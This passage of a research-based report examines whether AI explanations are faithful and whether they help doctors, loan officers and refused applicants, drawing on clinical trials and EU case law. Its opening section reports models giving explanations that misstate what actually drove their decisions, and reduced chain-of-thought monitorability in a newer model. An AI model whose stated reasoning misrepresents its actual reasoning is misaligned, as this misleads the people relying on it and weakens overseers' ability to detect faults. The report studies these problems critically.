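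These figures are less precise than their decimals suggest. When Young classified the same 10,276 cases in three ways, the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. Planted hints are also an unusual influence, and a model that omits a hint from its explanation may still accurately describe how it weighed a claimant's income.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested explanations on more ordinary material, including descriptions of heart patients and of people's incomes. They asked 18 models for a decision and an explanation. Other AI models then predicted what each model would decide in a similar case, with and without seeing the explanation. The score is

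(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the predictors are right 80 per cent of the time without the explanation and 86 per cent with it, the score is 0.06 / 0.20, or 30 per cent. The actual scores ranged from 11 to 37 per cent. A model's own explanations also helped the predictors more than explanations written by other models, even stronger ones, which suggests that a model's own explanations contain some information about it that other models lack.

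However, between 5 and 15 per cent of the explanations were so misleading that every predictor got the next case wrong. In one example, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car run into four men rather than swerve into four women, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve, so the stated principle was a poor description of whatever had decided the first case.

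These results are encouraging, but an explanation can help someone predict an output without describing how the model produced it. In Rudin's example, an explanation that attributed rearrest scores to race would have helped someone predict many scores correctly, even though the model did not use race.

Newer models may offer even less. Davies and Bearman quote OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, "shows a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability compared to previous models". Monitorability is how well an overseer can use the reasoning to spot bad behaviour. OpenAI also reported signs of lower faithfulness in some scenarios, and the model can do many more tasks without writing out any reasoning. Anthropic still finds unfaithful reasoning in its internal tests, but less often in more powerful models. No leading developer reports a comprehensive set of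 faithfulness tests, so a hospital or benefits office cannot compare products on faithfulness.

### Reading a model's internal activity

If the written reasoning is unreliable, researchers can try to examine the model's internal workings. Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, which lists the company's research on the inner workings of language models, begins with the admission that "nobody really knows how they work internally". A December 2025 entry describes language models trained to answer questions in ordinary words about their own activations, the values their units produce. A researcher could ask such a model what it was representing at a given moment instead of interpreting thousands of numbers.

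In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, described his team's move to what he considers a more pragmatic approach. The approach favours tasks that let researchers test whether a method helps with safety problems in current models.

Nobody could therefore comply with a law that demanded a complete account of a large language model's reasoning. A partial account may still be useful, for example to check whether a model represented a claimant's nationality while it assessed the claim. But a translation of internal activity is also a post-hoc explanation, and the translating model can be wrong, so the translation needs the same tests as a heat map. It also requires access to the model's internals, which an office that rents a commercial service usually does not have.

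### What would settle the question

A convincing trial would use the hospital's own network and the explanation method it intends to buy. An independent team would make several copies of the network, leave some unchanged, and plant a different fault in each of the others, such as reliance on a scanner mark or on the outline of the heart. Staff who did not know which copies were faulty would use the explanations to look for faults and report what they found. The team would count the faults the staff caught and the false alarms they raised about sound copies.

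A second group should get no explanations, only the same amount of time and permission to run the network on altered X-rays. Bilodeau and colleagues found that once the task is clearly defined, running a model repeatedly can work better than attribution methods. If the second group found as many faults, the hospital would do better to spend its money on direct testing. For a language model in a benefits office, the team could add irrelevant remarks to old case files and check whether the explanations mention the remarks that changed the result.

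Prediction tests that involve people should form the other half of the evidence. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), human users and AI judges make predictions before and after they see an explanation. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) uses the same design to compare written reasons with feature attributions put into words. Neither design by itself separates a faithful explanation from one that merely follows the model's usual pattern, but the choice of test cases can. In Rudin's example, the testers would pick defendants whose age and criminal record are unusual for their race. For these defendants, an explanation based on age and record would predict the right score, while one based on race would not.

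## Do explanations help professionals catch errors?

A heat map can pass every test of faithfulness without changing how a doctor works. When a network flags pneumonia because of a scanner mark and the map highlights that mark, the patient benefits only if the radiologist notices the highlight, works out what it means and overrules the flag. Researchers often test whether explanations help by giving some people an AI system's output alone and others the same output with an explanation.

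Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, pooled 33 studies from 27 articles. Participants chose between fixed options, and Haag compared the shares of correct decisions. To put different tasks on one scale, the analysis uses a measure called Hedges' g:

g = J × (M₁ − M₂) / SD

where M₁ and M₂ are the average accuracies of the two groups, SD is how widely individuals' accuracy varies within the groups, and J is a correction slightly below 1 that matters mainly for small samples. If the SD is 10 percentage points, a g of 0.5 means a gain of about 5 points.

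| Comparison | g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI with explanations against no AI | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| AI with explanations against AI alone | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |
| The same, only studies at low risk of bias | 0.05 | −0.04 to 0.14 |
| The same, only studies at high risk of bias | 0.28 | 0.11 to 0.45 |

With that SD, explanations added less than one percentage point to what people achieved with the AI's output alone. Even that may be an overestimate, because Haag rated each study's risk of bias from problems such as unclear randomisation or dropping participants afterwards, and the studies at highest risk reported the largest gains. The type of explanation made no clear difference: g was 0.11 for feature attributions, 0.07 for similar examples and −0.02 for counterfactuals, and these differences could easily be due to chance. Most of the studies used post-hoc methods,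 so the analysis provides little evidence about scoring tables and other inherently interpretable models.

An average effect near zero can also hide large effects in opposite directions. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, 2025), ten clinicians estimated the age of a foetus from ultrasound images, first alone, then with a model's estimate, and then with an explanation as well. Their average error fell from 23.5 days to 15.7 with the model's estimate and to 14.3 with the explanation, though the second drop was not statistically significant. When explanations were added, one clinician's agreement with the model rose from 49 to 98 per cent, while another's fell from 97 to 69 per cent. Neither the clinicians' age nor their experience predicted who would benefit. This variation occurred even though the model was a prototype network,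 the interpretable design that Rudin proposes for images.

Pooled accuracy also combines cases where the AI was right with cases where it was wrong. This is the more serious problem if the goal is for professionals to catch errors.

### How accuracy can rise while doctors catch fewer errors

Suppose doctors are deciding whether each of 1,000 X-rays shows pneumonia, and the AI is right about 900 of them. The answer is yes or no, so a doctor who rejects a wrong answer gives the right one. Explanations make the doctors more willing to accept the AI's answer, whether it is right or wrong.

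| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted, out of 900 | 765 (85%) | 855 (95%) |
| Wrong answers rejected, out of 100 | 60 (60%) | 30 (30%) |
| Correct decisions, out of 1,000 | 825 (82.5%) | 885 (88.5%) |

A vendor could truthfully advertise a gain of six percentage points, even though the doctors now catch 30 errors instead of 60. If the hospital has them review the AI's answers to catch its errors, the explanations have made them half as good at that job.

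In general,

accuracy = p × a + (1 − p) × r

where p is the share of cases the AI gets right, a is the share of right answers that doctors accept, and r is the share of wrong answers that they reject. The explanations look good here because p is high. If the AI were right in only 750 cases, the doctors would score 78.75 per cent either way, and with a worse AI the same explanations would lower their accuracy.

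A doctor who accepted every answer the AI gave would score 90 per cent, better than either group in the table, but would catch no errors. Judging doctors by accuracy alone therefore rewards them for not checking. Whether the explanations are worth having depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. They stop doctors from overruling 90 right answers but lead them to accept 30 more wrong ones. The explanations do more harm than good if accepting a wrong answer is, on average, more than three times as harmful as overruling a right one. That could easily be the case if the AI's errors were mostly missed infections and overruling its right answers mostly led to an extra scan.

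A useful experiment must therefore include wrong advice and report those results separately. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (2024) reports a benefit, but the researchers used only cases with correct advice, so they could not measure the effect of explanations when the advice is wrong (the second row of the table).

### Clinicians who saw the fault on the screen

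In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) gave clinicians advice from deliberately faulty models. The 457 participants were hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Each used symptoms, test results and a chest X-ray to judge whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease had caused patients' breathing to fail. They diagnosed two cases without AI, three with a reasonably accurate model and three with a biased one. A random half also saw heat maps meant to explain the models' advice.

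| Model | Change in accuracy without heat maps | Change in accuracy with heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The clinicians were 73.0 per cent accurate without AI. Biased models lowered their accuracy, and heat maps recovered only about two of the lost percentage points (confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). The maps may have helped somewhat, but even at the top of that range, the clinicians would still have done about four points worse than without AI.

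One biased model predicted pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over. University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes an X-ray on which the map made the fault visible by highlighting bones instead of lungs. The patient did not have pneumonia, but some clinicians diagnosed it anyway. Jabbour suggests that a clinician has to understand both the explanation and what it is communicating. A highlighted collarbone could mean that the model was estimating the patient's age, but a clinician could also mistake it for noise. Although the clinicians saw only three biased cases each and had little chance to notice a pattern, the experiment undermines the hope that doctors will spot a faulty model once they can see which parts of an image it used.

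Heat maps add little for specialists too. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5 per cent of the time on their own, 87.7 per cent with the AI's prediction, and 88.5 per cent with the prediction and a heat map. The gain from adding the heat map was not statistically significant.

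### Text that persuades people who cannot check it

A heat map at least leaves the reader to decide what it means, whereas a large language model can write a full argument for the diagnosis. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested how people respond to such an argument. *Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026, according to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*.

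In one of its two main experiments, 623 people without medical training looked at 12 photographs of skin and decided whether each showed melanoma or a harmless mole. They judged every image with and without AI, which was right about ten of the images and wrong about two. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of four formats.

| Format | Change when the AI was right | Change when the AI was wrong | Overall change |
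|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence only | +8.6 points | −14.6 points | +4.8 points |
| Heat map (Grad-CAM) | +9.5 points | −15.3 points | +5.5 points |
| Similar images with the same diagnosis | +10.9 points | −17.0 points | +6.3 points |
| Written explanation | +13.4 points | −21.1 points | +7.7 points |

As in the pneumonia example, each step down the table makes people more likely to follow the AI, whether it is right or wrong. Overall accuracy goes up because the AI was right 83 per cent of the time. Compared with the bare prediction, the written explanation raised accuracy by 4.8 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 6.5 points when it was wrong. If those effects stayed the same with a weaker AI, the explanation would lower overall accuracy once the AI was right less than about 58 per cent of the time.

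GPT-4V, an older OpenAI model, wrote the explanations, but a separate network had made the predictions, so the explanations gave reasons for the diagnosis without describing how the network reached it. GPT-4V rarely invented symptoms. When the network mistook an unusual mole for melanoma, GPT-4V cited features such as asymmetry that were partly there, so a lay reader could find them in the photograph. Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that lay people found explanations more convincing when they were vague or generic.

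Medical students may be almost as easy to mislead. *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 111 students who had not yet begun their main hospital placements. Each answered 25 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. They got 21 per cent correct without explanations, 23 per cent with correct AI explanations and 9 per cent with misleading ones, according to *Study* (Solan, 2026), a news report based on an unedited early version of the paper. Both kinds of explanation raised average confidence from 1.42 to about 1.9 on a three-point scale.

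The misleading explanations clearly did harm, but the finding that correct ones did not help is harder to interpret. By Solan's figures, students given misleading explanations picked the wrong option that the AI favoured about 64 per cent of the time, while students given correct explanations picked the right option only 23 per cent of the time. Perhaps the correct explanations pointed less plainly to one answer, since it would be strange for students to follow bad arguments so readily and ignore good ones. The questions were also too hard for these students, who would have scored 20 per cent by guessing among the five options. No group received the AI's answer without an explanation, so the trial cannot separate the effect of the explanation from the effect of the answer.

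### How far expertise protects

Xu and colleagues also tested 153 primary care doctors on the harder task of naming the skin disease in a photograph without a list of options. AI raised the share of correct first diagnoses by 21.5 percentage points. When the AI was wrong, the doctors' accuracy hardly changed in any format. The researchers call this resilience, and Columbia DBMI calls expertise a "firewall".

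The numbers support a weaker conclusion. Without AI, the doctors' first diagnosis was right only 11.5 per cent of the time, so their accuracy could not fall much. A doctor who replaced her own wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong diagnosis would not have lowered the score, though the patient might have received a different wrong treatment. To measure resilience, the researchers would have to count how often doctors adopted the AI's wrong answer.

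The researchers compared the doctors with 320 medical students on the same task and found more "deferential" participants among the students. But they counted participants as deferential if their answers were wrong on every case the AI got wrong. Someone who ignored the AI and got those two or three cases wrong on their own would count too. The measure therefore mixes deference with lack of skill, which may partly explain why deferential participants also did worse before they saw any advice.

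Zewe reports that clinicians did best with the prediction alone. They scored 8.1 points lower with written explanations, but that difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.27). The one benefit of written explanations was that doctors' confidence matched their accuracy better than it did without AI. This could help in a clinic, because a doctor who knows she is unsure can ask a colleague.

An experiment that left more room for accuracy to fall had less reassuring results. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review from October 2026, describes how Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Wrong suggestions reduced accuracy less among more experienced radiologists, but the drop was still large. The share of correct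 ratings fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent among very experienced ones. The setting was artificial, but the radiologists were rating images of a kind they knew well.

### Where written reasoning helped

The most encouraging result comes from *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026). In this study, 101 US radiologists each diagnosed 20 cases from a *New England Journal of Medicine* image quiz, answering in free text. Each case included a short history and at least one scan. One group worked alone, and the others received one of three kinds of advice from GPT-4: a standard answer with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with a short reason for each, or a single diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

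Radiologists who saw the AI's step-by-step reasoning scored 12.2 percentage points higher than those who worked alone and 7.2 points higher than those who saw its standard answer. Spitzer and colleagues attribute this to the radiologists' better ability to judge whether the advice was correct.

However, the study's own figures suggest that step-by-step reasoning did not help radiologists reject wrong advice. When both GPT-4's diagnosis and its explanation were wrong, radiologists followed the diagnosis in 30.4 per cent of cases with step-by-step reasoning and in 30.6 per cent with the standard answer. They followed correct advice somewhat more often with the reasoning, but they also received more of it. GPT-4 was right in 16 of the 20 cases when it reasoned step by step and in 15 when it did not. One extra right answer in 20 can add at most five points, so it could account for much of the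 7.2-point lead.

The researchers checked for this in two ways. The advantage remained when they adjusted for whether the advice was correct. It was no longer statistically significant when they kept only the cases in which GPT-4 was equally right or wrong in every format, though they note that this removes the cases where the advice made the most difference. Step-by-step reasoning may well have a benefit of its own, but this experiment does not show that it helps radiologists catch errors.

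The list of five diagnoses misled radiologists, who followed its top suggestion 80 per cent of the time when both the suggestion and its explanation were wrong. The format looks like good practice because doctors are used to weighing several possibilities, but Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five seems complete, which makes a doctor less likely to think of a sixth.

### Answers that are easy to check

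Much of this disagreement makes sense if people use an explanation to check an answer only when checking is easier than solving the problem themselves. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five experiments, with 731 participants in total, in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when verifying the answer took less effort than doing the task alone. A heat map doesn't save a radiologist that effort, because she still has to read the X-ray to find out whether the highlighted shadow is pneumonia.

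Explanations may help loan officers catch errors more than they help medical professionals. If an explanation attributes a refusal to two debts of $8,000 with the same lender, the loan officer can open the file and see in seconds whether someone entered one debt twice. A refusal attributed to a "spending pattern" gives her nothing to check, so she will probably accept it. This is a prediction, since the four main experiments here are all medical.

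Romeo and Conti (2025) reviewed 35 studies in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* and also found that explanations are often not enough to reduce over-reliance. They found that people who put more effort into checking recommendations are less likely to accept bad ones. Explanations that are too technical or too simple can strengthen misplaced trust, especially among less experienced professionals who know little about AI.

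The effect of explanations also depends on how good the AI is. GPT-4 alone outperformed every group of radiologists in Spitzer and colleagues' experiment. Nicolson and colleagues' model was off by 9.4 days on average, while the clinicians who saw its estimates and explanations were off by 14.3 days. When the AI is better than the people using it, anything that makes them agree with it more will raise their accuracy, even an unfaithful explanation, but the same persuasion does harm when the AI has a hidden fault, as in Jabbour and colleagues' experiment. A good result with an accurate model is therefore weak evidence that its explanations will help when the model fails.

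### Committing to a judgement first

If explanations mostly encourage agreement, the hospital could instead have the doctor record her own diagnosis before she sees the AI's answer. This commit-first design is a kind of cognitive forcing, which interrupts people so that they think before accepting a recommendation. The idea comes from checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" in medicine and aviation. According to *AI Watchdog*, cognitive forcing reduces over-reliance more reliably than explanations do, at least in one-off decisions.

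Xu and colleagues directly tested whether it matters when people see the AI's answer. Half of their participants judged each image before seeing the answer, and the other half saw the answer first and then reconsidered without it. Final accuracy differed between the two orders by 0.5 percentage points among lay people and 2 points among doctors, both well within chance. The share of deferential participants was 8.4 points higher among lay people who saw the AI's answer first, though this was not significant after adjustments. Among doctors, the largest increase was 19 points, with written explanations. These figures rest on the flawed definition of deference, but it distorts this comparison less because people in both orders faced similar cases.

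Other attempts have failed. *AI Watchdog* cites a study of psychiatric violence-risk decisions in which three forcing methods did not reduce the influence of biased recommendations on the 373 participants, particularly those who do not enjoy effortful thinking. In *Facilitating Trust Calibration in Artificial Intelligence–Driven Diagnostic Decision Support Systems* (2024), physicians judged the accuracy of the AI's list of diagnoses as they worked. They overestimated it by about 30 per cent, and their diagnoses were no better.

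*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) notes that in earlier work, the versions of these designs that reduced over-reliance most were often the ones users found frustrating or cumbersome. A hurried doctor may type anything into the first box to reach the second. Doctors may also stick to what they wrote. Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which diagnostic suggestions helped when doctors saw them before forming a hypothesis, but did very little afterwards.

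Early commitment could make people more certain without making them more accurate. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (2026), trainee radiologists rated mammograms first without AI and then with it. They changed their rating in 9.7 per cent of readings and their confidence in 19.2 per cent, and confidence rose much more often than it fell. No group took a second look without AI, so some of the increase may have come from looking twice.

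The pneumonia example shows how hard it is to raise overall accuracy by helping doctors catch more of an AI's errors. If the AI is right 90 per cent of the time, then in every 1,000 cases doctors lose nine correct decisions for each percentage point of right answers they stop accepting, and gain only one for each extra point of wrong answers they reject. A commit-first design that brought the number of errors caught back from 30 to 60 would therefore lower overall accuracy if it also cut acceptance of right answers by more than about 3.3 points. The hospital might still want the design, despite the lower accuracy, if the errors were dangerous enough.

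Warnings are easier to provide, but the evidence on them is mixed. *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail* (Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu, 2026) tested a general disclaimer on medical students and found it ineffective. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (2026) reports that warnings reduced how much people adopted an AI's bias. One group was told that the AI was wrong 20 per cent of the time, and a specific figure may work better than a general disclaimer. But the participants were 175 university students looking for an imaginary disease in made-up tissue samples.

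### The trial that hospitals still need

These experiments contain too few wrong answers to measure how well doctors catch them. In Spitzer and colleagues' study, 23 radiologists saw step-by-step reasoning and GPT-4 was wrong about four cases, which makes 92 decisions on wrong advice. Suppose a hospital wants an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in the rejection of wrong answers from 60 to 50 per cent. The usual formula gives

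n ≈ 7.84 × (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.5) / 0.1² ≈ 384

decisions on wrong answers in each group. With an AI that is right 90 per cent of the time, that means about 3,840 decisions per group, and in practice more, because one doctor's decisions tend to resemble each other. With an AI that is right 98 per cent of the time, it means more than 19,000. Researchers could save time by adding extra errors, but doctors who meet many errors become suspicious, and the result would not apply to an ordinary shift.

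Several hospitals could share the work, using old X-rays whose correct diagnoses they know, so that no patient is at risk. They would randomly assign radiologists to five groups:

- no AI
- the AI's output alone
- the output with the explanation that the hospital intends to use
- the output with a plausible explanation that has nothing to do with the model's calculation
- the output and the real explanation, but only after the radiologist has committed to a diagnosis

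Every group with AI would see the same outputs, which avoids the difficulty in Spitzer and colleagues' study. The fourth group would see a sham explanation, to test whether the real explanation informs people or just persuades them. If the sham raises acceptance as much as the real explanation does, the real one is working by looking convincing.

The wrong outputs should include some that a faithful explanation would expose, such as reliance on a scanner mark, and some that would come with a sensible-looking explanation. The radiologists should read the cases at their normal pace over several months, since people may check carefully in the first week but stop by the tenth. For each group, the researchers would report how many right answers the radiologists accepted, how many wrong ones they rejected, how serious the remaining mistakes were and how long the work took. A bank could run a similar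 trial by planting errors, such as a duplicated debt, in old loan applications. It would then know where the mistakes were without having to know whether refused applicants would have repaid.

If radiologists reject more wrong outputs with the real explanation than with the sham or no explanation, and still accept nearly as many right ones, hospitals would have good reason to show them explanations. If they instead accept more outputs, both right and wrong, the explanations should go only to the engineers who look for faults in the model.

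## Can people refused by an AI system use the explanation to challenge it?

An explanation helps a refused loan applicant challenge the decision only if it gives her a point that the bank has to answer. Unlike a radiologist who doubts an AI system's flag, she can't overrule the decision herself and has to persuade the bank to change it, usually without having seen the model, her own file or anyone else's.

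In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on what such an explanation must contain. The dispute began with a mobile phone contract.

### A contract for ten euros a month

An Austrian phone operator refused a customer, known in court as CK, a €10-a-month contract after an automated check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which sells credit assessments, rated her as not creditworthy. CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the company to give her "meaningful information about the logic involved", as the GDPR requires. Dun & Bradstreet went to court, arguing that trade secrecy excused it from telling her anything more, and lost in 2019. It had given CK a score and told her that it had weighted certain socio-demographic data about her equally.

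CK won her case but did not get a better explanation. The city of Vienna, which had to enforce the judgment, decided that the company had already done enough, although the company had told her nothing new. CK sued again, and a Vienna court appointed an expert to work out what the company owed her. The expert's list included her data, the mathematical formula, the value the company had given her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted the company to list the scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that CK could check whether the explanation was true.

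CK had good reason to want a check, because the explanation Dun & Bradstreet had sent her did not match the decision. It showed very good credit standing, while the profile behind the refusal treated her as unable to pay €10 a month.

### What the company has to explain

The Vienna court referred the case to the Court of Justice, which ruled on 27 February 2025 that CK could demand an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The Court reasoned that people must understand the reasons for a fully automated decision to properly exercise their rights under Article 22 of the GDPR to give their point of view on it and contest it. For fully automated decisions, the ruling largely settles the dispute over a right to explanation in favour of Goodman and Flaxman and against Wachter and colleagues.

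A company cannot satisfy this right by handing over its algorithm, because the Court held that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is concise and intelligible enough. It also held that a company must explain even a complicated system, so a bank cannot refuse on the grounds that nobody can follow its deep network. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell CK how much a change in her data would have changed the result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation. A bank with a short scoring table could probably comply by sending the applicant the table with her points filled in.

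The words "actually applied" also make accuracy a legal requirement. If the real profile differed from the result that Dun & Bradstreet gave CK, the company has to explain the difference. By the same reasoning, a bank that sent an applicant a LIME explanation that misdescribed its model would not meet its duty, though the Court did not discuss post-hoc methods. A list of the data would not be enough either. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the case, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), CK must be able to understand which of her data the company used and how it used them.

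Checking whether the data were correct is separate from explaining the decision, and the GDPR's general right of access already lets people see their data and look for mistakes. That right may be more useful than any explanation to an applicant whose bank entered a debt twice.

A company that claims trade secrecy still has to give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the applicant may see. The Court rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied access when it would compromise a trade secret, because a country cannot fix the result of this weighing in advance. US courts, by contrast, let the owner of COMPAS, the tool for predicting rearrest, keep its workings secret because the judge had separate reasons for the sentence.

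This arrangement protects CK from a flat refusal, but she may still have to rely on an official to check a formula that she cannot see. More than five years after she had first won, the Court sent its answers back to the court in Vienna without deciding her case.

### When a score counts as a decision

The phone operator refused CK on the basis of a score that Dun & Bradstreet had calculated. Splitting the work this way could have defeated her claim, because the right she relied on covers decisions that software makes alone. Dun & Bradstreet could have said that it made no decision, and the operator could have said that it did not know how the score worked.

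The Court had dealt with this problem in December 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. It held that a score from an outside agency counts as an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it, as Łukasz Górski explains in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law*. The Court had paused CK's case until it decided SCHUFA, and later relied on that ruling for the principle that people must be able to understand a decision before they contest it.

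A bank can still argue that the test is not met because its loan officers consider each application and do not draw strongly on the score. If the officers have three minutes per application, they probably do draw strongly on it, but the applicant would need evidence of how they work, and the bank holds that evidence.

### Three European rights

A refused applicant in the EU may now be able to use three different rights.

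| Right | When it applies | What she can ask for |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | Software alone makes a decision with legal or similarly significant effects, or produces a score on which the lender draws strongly | Meaningful information about the logic involved, and about the significance and expected consequences of the processing |
| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | Assessing whether she can repay a loan involves automated processing of personal data | A clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the processing and its effects on the decision |
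| AI Act, Article 86 | An organisation bases a decision with legal or similarly significant effects on a high-risk system listed in the Act's Annex III, and she considers that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights | Clear and meaningful explanations of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision |

The Consumer Credit Directive, which has applied since 20 November 2026, is the easiest for a loan applicant to use, because she does not have to show that software made the decision alone. Article 86 can also apply when a person makes the final decision. It covers the main elements of that decision, which would include anything important that a loan officer added to the score. But it does not help the patient with the flagged X-ray, because imaging software is a medical device and normally counts as high-risk under a different annex.

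Shortly before Article 86 of the AI Act was due to take effect, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed three sections of the Act's rules on high-risk systems. Article 86 is not in those sections, so the right to an explanation has formally applied since 2 August 2026. But it may have little practical effect before 2 December 2027, because the rule that classifies systems as high-risk is postponed until then. A bank could argue that it does not yet have a high-risk system to explain. An applicant could reply that Article 86 refers to the list in Annex III, which already exists. The bank's position is stronger for older systems, because the amended Act exempts most of those already on the market unless their design changes significantly.

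In the wording on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86*, the article gives way to other EU law "only to the extent" that the other law provides the same right. Górski therefore goes slightly too far in arguing that Article 86 does not apply to credit scoring. Górski is right in practice about ordinary consumer loans, because the directive covers nearly everything. But Article 86 could be a customer's only right to an explanation if a phone company employee looks at a credit score, does not draw strongly on it, and refuses the customer a contract. The directive probably does not cover phone contracts, and the GDPR right may not apply either.

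None of these rights specifies how much detail an explanation needs. Górski notes that an explanation of the "logic" could be anything from a statement that the bank used AI to a full set of formulas. In 2023 an Amsterdam appeal court required only the general weights a system gave each factor across all cases. These can mislead an applicant whose case was decided by a poor credit history, if income counts for half the score on average. The Court of Justice has since held that the right extends to the result of the particular decision, which makes the Amsterdam approach hard to defend.

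### What a counterfactual can prove

Wachter and colleagues proposed counterfactuals partly to help people challenge decisions. They argue that a counterfactual shows which facts affected the decision, so the applicant knows what to dispute. Huang and Grote quote their claim that counterfactuals could give people "greater protection" than the GDPR envisaged.

Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, argue that an explanation is not enough to show that a bank was wrong to refuse a loan. On their account, the applicant can challenge the refusal if it departs from either of two standards the bank already accepts. The first is the decision the bank would make if it knew who would repay. The second is the decision that the applicant's true data justify, given how much risk the bank has chosen to take.

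Their main example reduces an applicant's finances to a single number x between 0 and 1, which also equals her true chance of repaying. The bank wants to lend when that chance is above 0.5, but its model is badly wrong:

estimate = 2x if x is below 0.5, and 2 − 2x otherwise

Anna, at 0.20, is the applicant in their example. Ben, at 0.80, is a second applicant to the same bank.

| | Anna | Anna's counterfactual | Ben | Ben's counterfactual |
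|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| True chance of repaying | 20% | 26% | 80% | 74% |
| Model's estimate | 40% | 52% | 40% | 52% |
| Bank's decision | Refuse | Lend | Refuse | Lend |
| Right decision | Refuse | Refuse | Lend | Lend |

(Freiesleben and colleagues put Anna's counterfactual at 0.25, but there the estimate is exactly 0.5, which their own rule would refuse. The example works at 0.26.)

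Anna's counterfactual reveals a mistake, because two people with almost the same finances should get the same answer and here they do not. The mistake was lending to the person at 0.26, and the bank was right to refuse Anna. Ben has the same estimate as Anna and would also have needed a change of only 0.06, yet the bank was wrong to refuse him. So neither of them can tell from the size of the change whether the refusal was wrong.

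Ben has one more clue, which is that a lower x would have got him the loan. That is strange if a higher x means better finances. But someone at 0.60 would see the same backward pattern, even though the bank is right to lend to that person. The pattern shows that the model's estimates are wrong in that area, but it doesn't show that a particular decision is wrong.

The researchers prove that this holds more generally. Suppose a counterfactual or an Anchors rule conflicts with a sound intuition about lending, such as that similar people should get the same decision. Under the conditions of their theorems, it follows only that the model decides some similar case wrongly. When the conflict comes from LIME, it follows only that some nearby estimate is wrong. In a standard German credit dataset, they found a refused applicant whom the model would have accepted if he had asked for 1,382 instead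 of 1,344. Any bank would find it embarrassing to refuse someone for asking for too little, but this does not show that he would have repaid. (The model was a decision tree that the researchers let grow without limit. It was right 68 per cent of the time on data in which 70 per cent of applicants were good risks, so approving everyone would have worked better.)

These theorems are about what an applicant can prove, and weaker evidence can still justify reviewing a decision. Freiesleben and colleagues also deliberately leave out discrimination. If a bank refused an applicant but would have lent to her had she been white, she has grounds for complaint even if she would not have repaid the loan.

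### Evidence that should reverse a decision

Freiesleben and colleagues propose three kinds of evidence that can justify reversing a decision: conflicting predictions from equally good models, wrong data, and relevant facts that the model did not use.

Suppose the bank trains 20 equally good models on the same data, and 14 refuse an applicant while six accept her. If accepting her is right, 14 models are wrong, and if refusing her is right, six are. So whichever answer is right, a model picked at random from this family has at least a 30 per cent chance of being wrong about her:

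chance of error ≥ min(14/20, 6/20) = 0.30

This is useful but limited evidence that the refusal was wrong. The smaller of the two shares can never exceed one half, so the formula cannot show that a refusal is more likely wrong than right. The 30 per cent also describes the process of picking a model. If refusing her was right, the bank's model was right, no matter how many of the others would have approved her. Disagreement among the models is a good reason for a person to reconsider the application, but not for reversing the refusal automatically. Agreement would not prove the refusal right either, because all 20 models learned from the same data and may share a mistake.

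An applicant has a much stronger case when the data are wrong. A bank's records may contain an old job, a duplicate entry or a court judgment against someone with the same name. Suppose a bank lends at scores of 0.43 and above, and an applicant scored 0.35 because the bank entered one of her debts twice. If she can prove the mistake and her corrected score is 0.46, the bank has to reverse its decision or question its own model. If her corrected score is only 0.40, the refusal stands. She therefore needs to see her data and have the model run again with the right figures. The new run produces a counterfactual, but one that she has chosen and can support with documents, so the disagreement with Wachter and colleagues is smaller than it first seems.

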